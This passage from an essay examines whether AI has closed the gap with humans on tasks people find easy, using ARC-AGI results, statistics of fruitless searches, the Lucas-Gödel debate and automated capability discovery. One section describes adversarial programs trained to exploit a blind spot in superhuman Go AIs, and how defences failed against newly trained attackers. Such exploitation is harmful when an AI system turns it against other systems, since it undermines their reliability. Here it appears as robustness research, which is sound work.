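It is harder to tell whether the 62.7% reflects wasted moves or unfinished games. According to Constantin's article, Astra solved the same 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting on both harnesses. With 55 games and at least six settings, there were at least 330 combinations, and Astra probably solved nearly all of them with the adapter. If so, it left around half of its games unfinished on the standard harness, averaged over all settings, though the share was probably smaller at maximum effort. Excess moves alone therefore don't explain the difference between the harnesses.

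### OpenAI's case against the standard setup

OpenAI had raised the issue five weeks before GPT-6 appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped solve open problems in mathematics and had beaten a Pokémon game, yet it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can play. When OpenAI's researchers read the model's attempts, they found two faults in the official harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from the record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so the model lost its early observations.

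The researchers changed both settings and ran the public games again. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. OpenAI argued that these settings better reflect what the model can do in ordinary use, because it uses the same ones in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

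This is strong evidence about the model's low score, since the two runs used the same games and model. It is weaker evidence of how the model compares with rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the private games, which are harder.

ARC Prize gives two reasons for testing every model with the same setup. If each developer chose its own software, a difference in scores might come from the software rather than the models. *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that a future AGI will not need "task-specific external handholding" when it meets a new task. People who take the test at the testing centre get no custom software or briefing.

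The second argument is strong against the Duke harness, which helped a lot on TR87 and not at all on BP35, but much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if they are open to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses itself and published both scores.

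The two arguments answer different questions. A common harness is a reasonable choice for ranking models, though it can penalise a model that its developer trained to work with its reasoning intact. The gap claim is about whether a given system can do what people find easy. That system has to include some harness, since a model without one cannot see the screen or press a key. But the same general-purpose harness must serve for every task, because if a person picks a different one for each game, that person does some of the work of understanding the game.

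By that standard, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter closed the gap on the 55 private games in September 2026. It finished all of them, using software that its developer also uses for other work. The same model left games unfinished on the standard harness, but there it forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few written notes, while the human testers kept their memories throughout. These are different tasks. Nobody has shown that people find the model's version easy, and most would probably find it maddening. Until ARC Prize tests people under the same handicap, failures on the standard harness are weak evidence of a gap between people and AI, though they do show that the model is poor at deciding what to write down.

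In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model saturated the test, which is fair for the adapter result. But Constantin quotes ARC Prize as "not claiming that it is AGI" and Knoop as writing that the evidence for calling it AGI is still lacking.

### One system or many

The foundation's 2026 contest also produced high scores, but from systems that ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes as purpose-built. Entries run offline on limited hardware, and the *Leaderboard* gives their budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The previous year's best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, a score the system earned offline on the hidden part of the test, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline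 Puzzle Test* (2026).

Faisal reports that the research company Tufa Labs won the separate contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and that Fields Model came second. The winning score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, but the comparison is rough because the contest uses a different set of hidden games.

These results show that some AI can solve most of the puzzles cheaply, but not that any one AI can do everything people find easy. The clearest example is a small model Faisal mentions, which was trained from scratch and has 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, while the AI systems in the test's launch table, some of them far larger, had scored 4% or less. If "hard for AI" means hard for every AI, the puzzles this model solves no longer count as hard, even though it presumably couldn't book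 a flight or explain a joke.

A defender of the many-systems reading could combine the specialists into one package, with a program that passes each task to the right one. This package is arguably a single system, but the program can choose only among the specialists it has. When somebody invents a new kind of task, a person has to build another specialist, whereas people don't need anyone to extend them when they meet a new game. The package would therefore close the gap only for the kinds of task its builders had thought of, while the gap claim is about tasks that people have yet to invent.

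People still do much of this choosing, as Frieder's contest entry shows. It uses the same open-source language model in both contests, but a person designed a different procedure for each. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model independently write and test small programs that turn the input into the output, and another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the games, each copy tries short runs of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can read after its working memory has filled up. Frieder attributes the high scores (87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards) to many such choices rather than to any single component.

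This is the main reason ARC Prize discounts systems prepared for its tests. Chollet's formula would mark a system down for a strategy that its designer supplied, but the test cannot make that correction because it counts only the system's moves. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the extreme example of a program, released by the foundation, that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had recorded. The program has learned nothing and would fail any new game.

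For this reason, the official leaderboard leaves out results on the public games and tries to list only systems without special preparation. ARC Prize puts results from game-specific harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, which it does not normally verify, and warns readers not to take them as progress towards AGI. Training a model on many lookalike games also counts as preparation, though outsiders may find it hard to detect.

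The boundary between preparation and general ability also shifts over time. The paper cites chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Outsiders first applied the technique to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to follow the same path. Some contest systems already rely on fairly general ideas. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's top paper prize for a method that stores everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* explains that Tufa Labs deliberately kept an earlier entry light and generic, and credited its gains to better underlying models and the use of images. Such a technique deserves more credit than a list of hints for one game, whoever invented it, provided the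 same system can use it on other kinds of tasks.

By November 2026, single models had nearly solved all three tests without combining specialists. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Fable 5.2 has 98.5% on the first test (ARC-AGI-1), 93.8% on the second and 97.72% on the third. It still missed some puzzles, but some of its wrong answers may be due to faults in the puzzles. Ten entries on the list, from three companies, have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. If they all missed the same puzzles, it would be worth checking the answer key before counting those puzzles as part of the gap.

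## Could anyone know that no such tasks remain?

Suppose everyone agreed on which tasks are easy for people and on what counts as failure. Someone would still have to establish that a given system fails none of them, and one objection to the gap claim is that nobody ever could. The argument has three premises:

1. The number of possible tasks is unlimited.
2. Every search for tasks that a system fails is finite.
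3. To say that a system has no gap is to say something about all the tasks that people find easy.

A single failure can therefore rule AGI out, but no run of successes can confirm it. Similarly, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, starts from that remark and works out how much testers can infer from a search that finds no bugs.

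### How far the premises hold

Some families of tasks are finite but still too large for anyone to check. An ARC output grid has at most 900 cells in ten colours, which allows 10^900 different grids of the largest size. Pointing out that such families are finite therefore doesn't weaken the objection. A better reply is that many tasks can share one skill. A system with a correct method for addition can do endlessly many sums, so an unlimited supply of tasks need not bring an unlimited supply of ways to fail.

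The premise about finite searches is true of testing, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. Some software tools can prove that a program behaves correctly on every input. But they need an exact description of correct behaviour, and nobody has one for "whatever people find easy", which depends on facts about people.

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no computable procedure can reliably certify AGI. The argument is modeled on a classic result that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. Such results rule out a single method that gives the right verdict on all possible systems, but a proof about one particular system could still be possible. Nobody knows what such a proof would look like for a large AI model.

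Whether the claim concerns all tasks depends on how one reads it. If AGI requires that there be no task that people find easy and the system fails, the objection applies in full. On the search reading, it is enough that nobody can find such a task. This looks safer but has a similar problem, because confirming it would require knowing the outcome of every search people could make.

On the evidence reading, a long search that finds no such tasks merely supports the conclusion that a system is AGI. A defender of this reading can accept the whole argument, because it rules out only certainty, but would still need to say how strong the support is.

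### Could the gap ever be strictly empty?

Some tasks seem to guarantee that every system has a gap. Suppose someone asks an AI system "Will you answer no to this question?" and it has to reply truthfully with yes or no. Either reply would be false, "no" because the system would then have answered no, and "yes" because it would not have. A bystander asked whether the system answers no can wait for its reply and then answer correctly. So for every system there is a task that people find easy and the system cannot do. If this task counts, no gap is empty, and the gap claim implies that AGI is impossible.

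The device comes from an older dispute about minds and machines. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. For any consistent machine that proves statements of arithmetic, one can construct a true statement that it cannot prove, called its Gödel sentence. Lucas claimed that a human can see that this sentence is true, and so can do something the machine cannot. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms does not help, because the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence.

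C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), takes no side on whether minds are machines but denies that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" can settle the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out Whiteley's counterexample, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. But if he can't assert it, the sentence is true, and everyone else can state it without difficulty.

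Philosophers have disagreed about how closely this matches the machine's situation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas Hofstadter made an argument similar to Whiteley's, while Martin and Engleman defended Lucas. Paul Benacerraf separately objected that nobody can write a Gödel sentence for a system without understanding how it works, and that the human mind may be too complicated for that. The yes-or-no question avoids both disputes because it works on anyone who has to answer it, and the person asking doesn't need to know how the answerer's mind or program works.

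Whether the question reveals a gap depends on how one describes the task. No human can say truthfully whether *they themselves* will answer no, so that version was never easy for humans. People can say truthfully whether *A* will answer no, and A can't, but a similar task can be written about any named person. In a panel of ten, the other nine people can say truthfully whether Maria will answer no, and Maria can't. By ARC Prize's standard of two solvers in ten, this is an easy task that Maria fails. Everyone else would fail a similar task about themselves, so by this criterion no human would have general intelligence.

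The gap claim therefore needs a rule for which tasks count. One option is to rewrite any task about the machine as the same task about the human trying to solve it, and to count the task only if people still find it easy. Grid puzzles and laundry pass this test because they don't refer to the solver, but the yes-or-no question fails.

The rule does not cover every case. Most adults can name a street they walked down as a child, but a machine that never had a childhood cannot do so truthfully. One would have to exclude that task on other grounds, perhaps because it depends on the solver's past rather than on any ability. Settling the exclusions in advance also matters, because otherwise a defender could exclude each task that AI fails until no gap remained.

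### Legg's theorem

Even with self-referring tasks excluded, a theorem about prediction might seem to raise the same problem. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considered programs that read a string of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. He proved that for every such predictor, some program generates a sequence on which the predictor gets every digit wrong.

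The proof is a recipe for building the sequence. The first digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses when given an empty string. Each later digit is the opposite of what it guesses when given the digits so far. If a predictor guesses 0 at first and then expects the last digit to repeat, the recipe gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor never gets a digit right. A predictor that makes random choices does no better than a coin toss if the recipe always picks the digit it is less likely to guess.

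People spot the pattern in 1, 0, 1, 0 immediately, so this crude predictor fails at a task they find easy. A sequence that defeats a large AI model can be built the same way, but finding each next digit means running the model and reversing its output. Someone who saw only the digits would probably see no pattern. Legg also shows that the shortest program for the sequence is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the predictor. For a model with many billions of parameters, that limit allows sequences far too complicated for any human to learn. The theorem rules out a machine that can predict every sequence, but it gives no reason to think that the sequences a strong predictor gets wrong are easy for people.

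Another result in the same paper is more favourable to the gap claim. For any limit on complexity, some predictor eventually learns every sequence below the limit. If the sequences that people find easy all come from fairly short programs, a single predictor could learn all of them and have no gap in this domain. Legg assumes unlimited data and computing time, so the result does not show whether the predictor learns as efficiently as people do. The construction uses the number of programs below the limit that produce digits forever, and no general method can calculate that number for every limit. A predictor without a gap can therefore exist even though no general method can identify it, which is a mathematical version of the objector's point about knowledge.

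### What a fruitless search is worth

A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a serious complication can't conclude that the risk is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends using 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the probability of an event that has not occurred in n cases, when n is above 30. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

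If an AI system makes 300 independent attempts without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. A system with failure rate p gets through n attempts without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so a system that failed more than 1% of the time would rarely get through all 300.

By this rule, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 is at most about 5%, because it finished all 55 private games with the more favourable harness. This assumes the games are independent draws. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 games without a failure. Checking that people can do them would cost about $390,000, at roughly $130 for each panel of ten human testers, excluding the cost of the games. The rule also applies to subgroups. If 30 of 300 tasks involve jokes, the limit for jokes is about 10%.

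More importantly, the limit holds only for tasks drawn in the same way. ARC Prize used human testing to make the three evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2 statistically alike, so a score on one should predict the scores on the others. No comparable matching links scores on these grid puzzles to performance on tasks like doing laundry. Majumdar proves that a system can meet a definition of AGI for one mix of tasks and stop meeting it after an arbitrarily small change in the mix, if the change adds tasks on which its performance collapses.

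Deliberately searching for failures can find ones that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails one task in 10,000, a random sample of 300 tasks has a 97% chance of containing no failures, but a test designer who suspects where the weakness lies may find one on the first attempt.

Usually a search does find some failures, and the question is whether more kinds remain. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a problem of this form while breaking the German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new is

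number of kinds that have appeared exactly once ÷ number of attempts.

If 40 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt shows a new kind is about 4%. This is because each of the 1,000 attempts was equally likely to come last, and any of the 40 that produced those failures would have shown a new kind of failure if it had.

The 4% is only an estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee on the margin of error for independent samples. For 1,000 attempts, it works out to about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case, but guaranteeing a margin of one point would take about 260,000 attempts.

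We also can't work out from the 4% how many kinds remain, since it could come from one fairly common kind or from thousands of rare ones. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed with a formula that also uses the number seen exactly twice. If 20 kinds of task had appeared twice, the formula would suggest at least 40²/(2 × 20) = 40 further kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach to situations that testers have met too few times to trust a system with. This is useful here because a single success on a kind of task is weak evidence that the system can handle it.

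Böhme's example shows why such estimates are better than a general feeling that the search is no longer finding anything new. A fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many altered inputs, tested an image-processing library for a week. Each path through the program's code counted as a "kind".

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that had appeared exactly once | 447 | 95 |
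| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for the next new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | about 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

Roughly speaking, the search was far from finished after 12 hours and nearly finished after 24, but someone who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have thought the opposite.

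Böhme adds that these figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. People who invent tasks for AI have a similar limit, but nobody can describe it. They also learn from each success and try variations on it, so their attempts are not independent. Fuzzers do this too, and Böhme still found that the estimates became more accurate as testing went on. His experiments covered six programs and totaled more than eight months of running time. It is an open question whether this would hold for human designers.

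### Replacing "impossible" with a stated effort

A defender can reply that every general claim about the world has these limits. No trial can show that a drug never harms anyone, yet regulators still approve drugs. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a different test for AGI, concedes that several of its requirements cover more cases than anyone could check, and it treats finite samples as empirical support. Böhme similarly answers Dijkstra by arguing that testing can show the absence of bugs with a likelihood we can estimate.

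The defender can then replace "impossible" with a specified amount of searching. For example, the test could be that a thousand people, given a year, full access to the system and a cash prize for every success, found no task that at least half of untrained adults can do and the system can't. Anyone could check whether that had happened. The numbers are arbitrary, but so is the 95% confidence level used in medical trials. However, the defender has now moved to the evidence reading, so the verdict can be wrong.

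This reply defeats the absolute form of the objection, but the comparison with drugs is too generous. Patients in a trial at least roughly resemble the patients who will later take the drug, whereas nobody has a list of human-easy tasks to sample from, and designers try whatever occurs to them. Scientists also extend general laws to untested cases because a theory explains why the laws should hold there. No such theory supports the gap claim, so the only evidence comes from the search, which covers an unknown share of those tasks.

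### When the searchers run out of ideas

People might well stop finding gaps before the gaps are gone. They often do the easiest tasks without noticing, which makes them hard to think of as tasks. Some weaknesses may appear only after weeks of working with a system, and few testers will look for that long. Testers also run out of money. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) points out that designing every game from scratch takes so much labour that it can limit the number and variety of games.

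A search can also seem nearly complete just before it finds much more. Ten minutes into Böhme's fuzzing run, the tool had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. A new task format could similarly reveal many more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

AI systems can now do much of the searching. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model invent tasks for another, at a cost of about 10 cents per task. The first model writes a family of tasks as a short program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It discards ideas too similar to earlier ones and adjusts the difficulty to the other model's performance.

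With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks. Some of the tasks that the model failed would look trivial to a person. In one, it had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but didn't replace "dog".

After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of proposals were still new, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run, so the search had slowed but was nowhere near finished. (The figure counts all new tasks, including those the model could do, so it is not a rate of new failures.) When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented the tasks instead, it produced 2,873 new ones for GPT-4o, many in areas that GPT-4o had never proposed. If one model finds no such tasks, that is therefore weak evidence that none remain, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are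 old as of December 2026, and today's models should search much better.

Automated search weakens the worry about human imagination, since Lu and colleagues designed theirs partly to find the "unknown unknowns" that human test-writers don't think to include. On the search reading, it also delays AGI, because people can find more tasks with such tools than without them.

People are still needed when AI generates the tasks. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of GPT-4o's tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring mostly agreed with the reviewers, but it was slightly too lenient and less reliable on very difficult tasks. Leniency is the worse fault for this purpose because it hides failures. The reviewers estimated each task's difficulty without having to solve it. Establishing that a task is easy for humans still requires testing it on a panel of people, which at ARC Prize's rates costs about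 1,300 times as much as inventing the task. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* likewise predicts that people will have to check whether generated games are meaningful and possible to learn.

Lu and colleagues suggest that models could also train on the tasks the search produces. That might close real gaps in ability, but it would make the next search by the same method less informative, because success on tasks like those a system has trained on is weak evidence that it can do the other things people find easy. Testers would need a searcher whose ideas had not been used in the training.

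## Does determined search always find new gaps?

So far, each time AI systems have caught up on one set of tasks that people find easy, somebody has soon produced another set that they can't do. If this pattern continued forever, the gap claim would imply that AGI will never arrive. How strongly the past cases support that prediction depends on what they have in common and whether anything about them is changing.

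### Three tests in seven years

The ARC series has the best-documented record.

| Test | Launch | Early AI scores | Later AI score | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% in December 2024 | about five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 4% or less | 84.6% by February 2026, above 90% later that year | 11 months to reach 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 99.9% in September 2026, with the more favourable harness | over five months |

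The February figure comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the tests.

Each test seems to have lasted about half as long as the one before, or less. If each later test lasted half as long as its predecessor, all future versions together would last only about five more months. Three data points are too few to support a forecast, but this induction is no worse than the one behind the claim that the gap will never close. The trend also depends on which date counts as the start of a test. ARC Prize released six preview games for the third test in July 2025, and the best system scored 12.58% on them, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Counted from the preview, the third test lasted 14 months, longer than the second.

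One test of the induction is Chollet's forecast, in ARC Prize's December 2024 post, that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 while a smart person would score over 95%. The part about o3 came true. The version OpenAI released, which differed from the preview Chollet had seen, scored 3%, as Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025. The part about people is harder to check, because the average test-taker's score of 60% doesn't show how a smart person would do.

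Forecasts about what would stay hard have been less accurate. Before the third test came out, the organisers expected AI systems to need far more moves than people in an unfamiliar game, even when they finished it. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, had used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. In January 2026, the organisers wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that high accuracy on the grid puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but doing it efficiently still depended on "fundamental science and new ideas". Eleven months later, by Faisal's account, four contest teams passed 85% on the second test with systems that can run offline. The contest also restricts computing, and Frieder's entry had only four graphics processors and twelve hours. Either researchers found the new ideas within the year, or solving the puzzles efficiently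 required fewer of them than the organisers thought.

The record therefore supports the narrow generalization that designers who know today's best model can build a test it fails, but it is weak evidence of which failures will last.

Even this success is partly a selection effect. ARC Prize launches a test only if current systems do badly on it, so every launch was bound to reveal a gap. Outsiders don't see the formats that designers dropped because models could already handle them. The list of published tests would look the same if designers had discarded two ideas for every one they kept in 2019 and two hundred for every one they keep now.

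The later tests uncovered tasks that were already hard for AI. GPT-3 would have failed the games of ARC-AGI-3 in 2020 if anyone had built them. Finding more gaps with each new test doesn't show that there are infinitely many. It would be more useful to know how long each new gap took to find.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind searched a wider range of tasks for *Humanity's First Exam*. They started from embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. They sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

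A question qualified only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to judge it simple, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. The finished exam has 136 of these questions and three close variants of each, for a total of 544.

Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a family of four questions as passed only if the model answers all four correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged about 86% on this score. Faisal (2026), *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives a breakdown ranging from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for the weakest model, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 73.7%.

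GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time, because 0.978^16 is roughly 0.70. It actually passed 92.4% of the families. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in a small number of families, perhaps ten of the 136, where it goes wrong repeatedly, which suggests specific weaknesses more than a general tendency to make errors.

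The top five models all scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so no task on the exam is a complete blind spot for them. Whether the exam shows a gap for these models depends on whether a task counts as hard when a system usually, but not always, gets it right.

According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The selection favoured people by dropping questions that the raters found hard and keeping ones that a model had got wrong, but the best models still scored higher on a single attempt. People might be more consistent across 16 answers, since someone who can count mugs can usually count them again, but an average over single attempts can't show that.

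About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the two largest groups were errors about position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

Text-only trick questions now produce fewer failures than they used to. In one that spread on social media in February 2026, someone wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. Several popular chatbots recommended walking. A single widely shared question soon stops being a useful test because developers see it too, so a larger collection better shows how models now handle such questions. SimpleBench has over 200 questions about everyday situations, many of them tricks. Nine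 people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and its website used to say that this beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. The team has since struck out that statement and the words "Still Surpasses" in the heading, presumably because a newer model has caught up.

Visual tasks still show large gaps between people and AI. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported results on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Newer models may do better. In October, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) included one task that 93.3% of 30 people got right and on which no model exceeded 7.2%. Some other tasks in that test were hard for people, who averaged 70% overall and 23.3% on their worst task. But the one task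 shows that a search in late 2026 could still find a wide gap on questions that take people a few minutes each.

### Go programs and the repairs that failed

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program only to beat it. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo until it found moves that made KataGo blunder badly. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but was otherwise a bad player that human amateurs could beat. Developers have since tried to remove the weakness.

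The attacker's best trick was to let KataGo form a circular chain of stones and then slowly surround the chain. KataGo treated the stones as safe until it was too late to save them. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help. Following such a position takes some knowledge of Go, so the task isn't easy for humans in the gap claim's sense, but a competent club player could see a danger that a superhuman program missed.

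KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of the other two alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the second used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat it.

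This supports the induction, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner and so should be an easy place to make a system robust. But Tseng and colleagues also found that most of the new attacks that worked reliably were versions of the ring. A long series of successful attacks can therefore come from one weakness that nobody has properly repaired, and counting each attack as a new gap would count that weakness several times.

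### One missing ability or many blind spots

The Go result raises the question of what causes the wider series of gaps. AI systems might lack one general ability, such as learning a new idea from a few examples, so that each new test exposes the same lack in a different form. In that case, gaps should keep turning up until someone supplies the ability, and then disappear more or less together. Or the systems might have many separate blind spots, which developers fix one at a time. Gaps should then become gradually rarer and harder to find, with no obvious end.

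Vahdati and colleagues found that very different methods all scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they attribute this to a shared difficulty with combining several rules. But a harder benchmark would lower every method's score even if each method had a different weakness. The newest results in their survey also fit this pattern poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 93.0% to 68.8%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think from about 96% to 84.6%.

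In December 2024, Chollet offered a more specific diagnosis. He said older language models could retrieve stored routines but could not recombine them into a new one for an unfamiliar task, and that the line of models leading to o3 had fixed this. He also warned that the fix was limited, because o3 composed its routines in words and couldn't run them to see whether they worked. When o3 was tested on the next set of puzzles, it scored 3%. The diagnosis may have been right but incomplete, since fixing this one general weakness did not close the gap.

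Several recent visual tests report failures that many models share, which look like evidence for a common cause. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to guesses about things outside the picture, and 5% to faulty logic. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model failed on 61.8% of the counting questions. It also found that models had uneven strengths, with GPT-6 Astra behind the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour.

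Shared failures are weaker evidence of a deep limit than they seem, because companies train similar models on similar data, which could easily give them the same set of unrelated blind spots. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to go wrong on the same experiments. Both gave answers that were more confident and less varied than people's. This pattern could come from a deep limit on how they reason or from a habit that both picked up in training.

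Differences between models can also mislead. Models that solve few questions can solve different ones by chance, even if they share the same weaknesses. *An Exam for Active Observers* reports that its six models succeeded on largely different questions, but GPT-5.5 solved only nine of the 85 and Claude Fable 5 solved three. If those successes were lucky guesses, the two models would have had about a third of one question in common on average. Both models failed at least 73 of the same questions.

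A third possibility combines the two explanations. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that AI systems reason well only where their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that people don't depend on coverage in the same way. If so, one general fault would produce many different failures wherever coverage was thin. Developers could keep reducing the number of failures by adding data without correcting the fault.

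An experiment could separate these explanations better than another round of scores. Researchers could take the 20 skills that remain in Humanity's First Exam, train a model until it is reliable at ten of them, and retest it on the other ten. If it improved about as much on the untrained skills, the failures probably had a shared cause. If it improved only on the ten it was trained on, then either the failures were probably a list of separate blind spots, or the training taught those ten skills without fixing a shared fault. Testing the model on skills that nobody had thought of when the training began would help distinguish between those two possibilities.

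The evidence from late 2026 best fits a view between these two, that models have a few broad weaknesses. Visual perception is the best documented. Models can do very well on ARC's grid puzzles despite seeing poorly, because they usually receive the grids as digits. Their results on the puzzles and games count against a general inability to learn from a few examples, while the large number of errors in one area suggests that the gaps are not just unrelated oddities.

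### Searching for human failures

A determined search also finds simple tasks that people fail. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have short fins at their ends, and the line whose fins open outwards looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. A short program that counts pixels would give the right answer every time.

Searchers can use machines to find such failures. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues slightly altered photographs so that image-recognition programs would misclassify them. People also made more mistakes when they saw the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. They are much harder to fool this way when they have more time to look.

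Verbal questions can also expose human errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered everyday questions, such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali, who was facing the city and then turned right, and got some of them wrong. Their answers were moderately consistent when they saw the same questions again later, so at least some of the errors were more than lapses of attention.

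Humanity as a whole can't fail the test in the gap claim, because the test consists of tasks that people find easy. A reversed test would consist of tasks that are easy for a pocket calculator and hard for people, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers. As long as people worked in their heads, one could go on finding such tasks forever, and by that standard humans would never have general intelligence.

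Any mind with a particular structure probably has weaknesses that a differently built mind can find, so an endless supply of failures is not unique to AI. But searchers have an advantage against AI. A human opponent soon grows suspicious of repeated tricks, while an AI system that forgets each attempt can be asked thousands of questions, and any fault they reveal is shared by every copy of the system.

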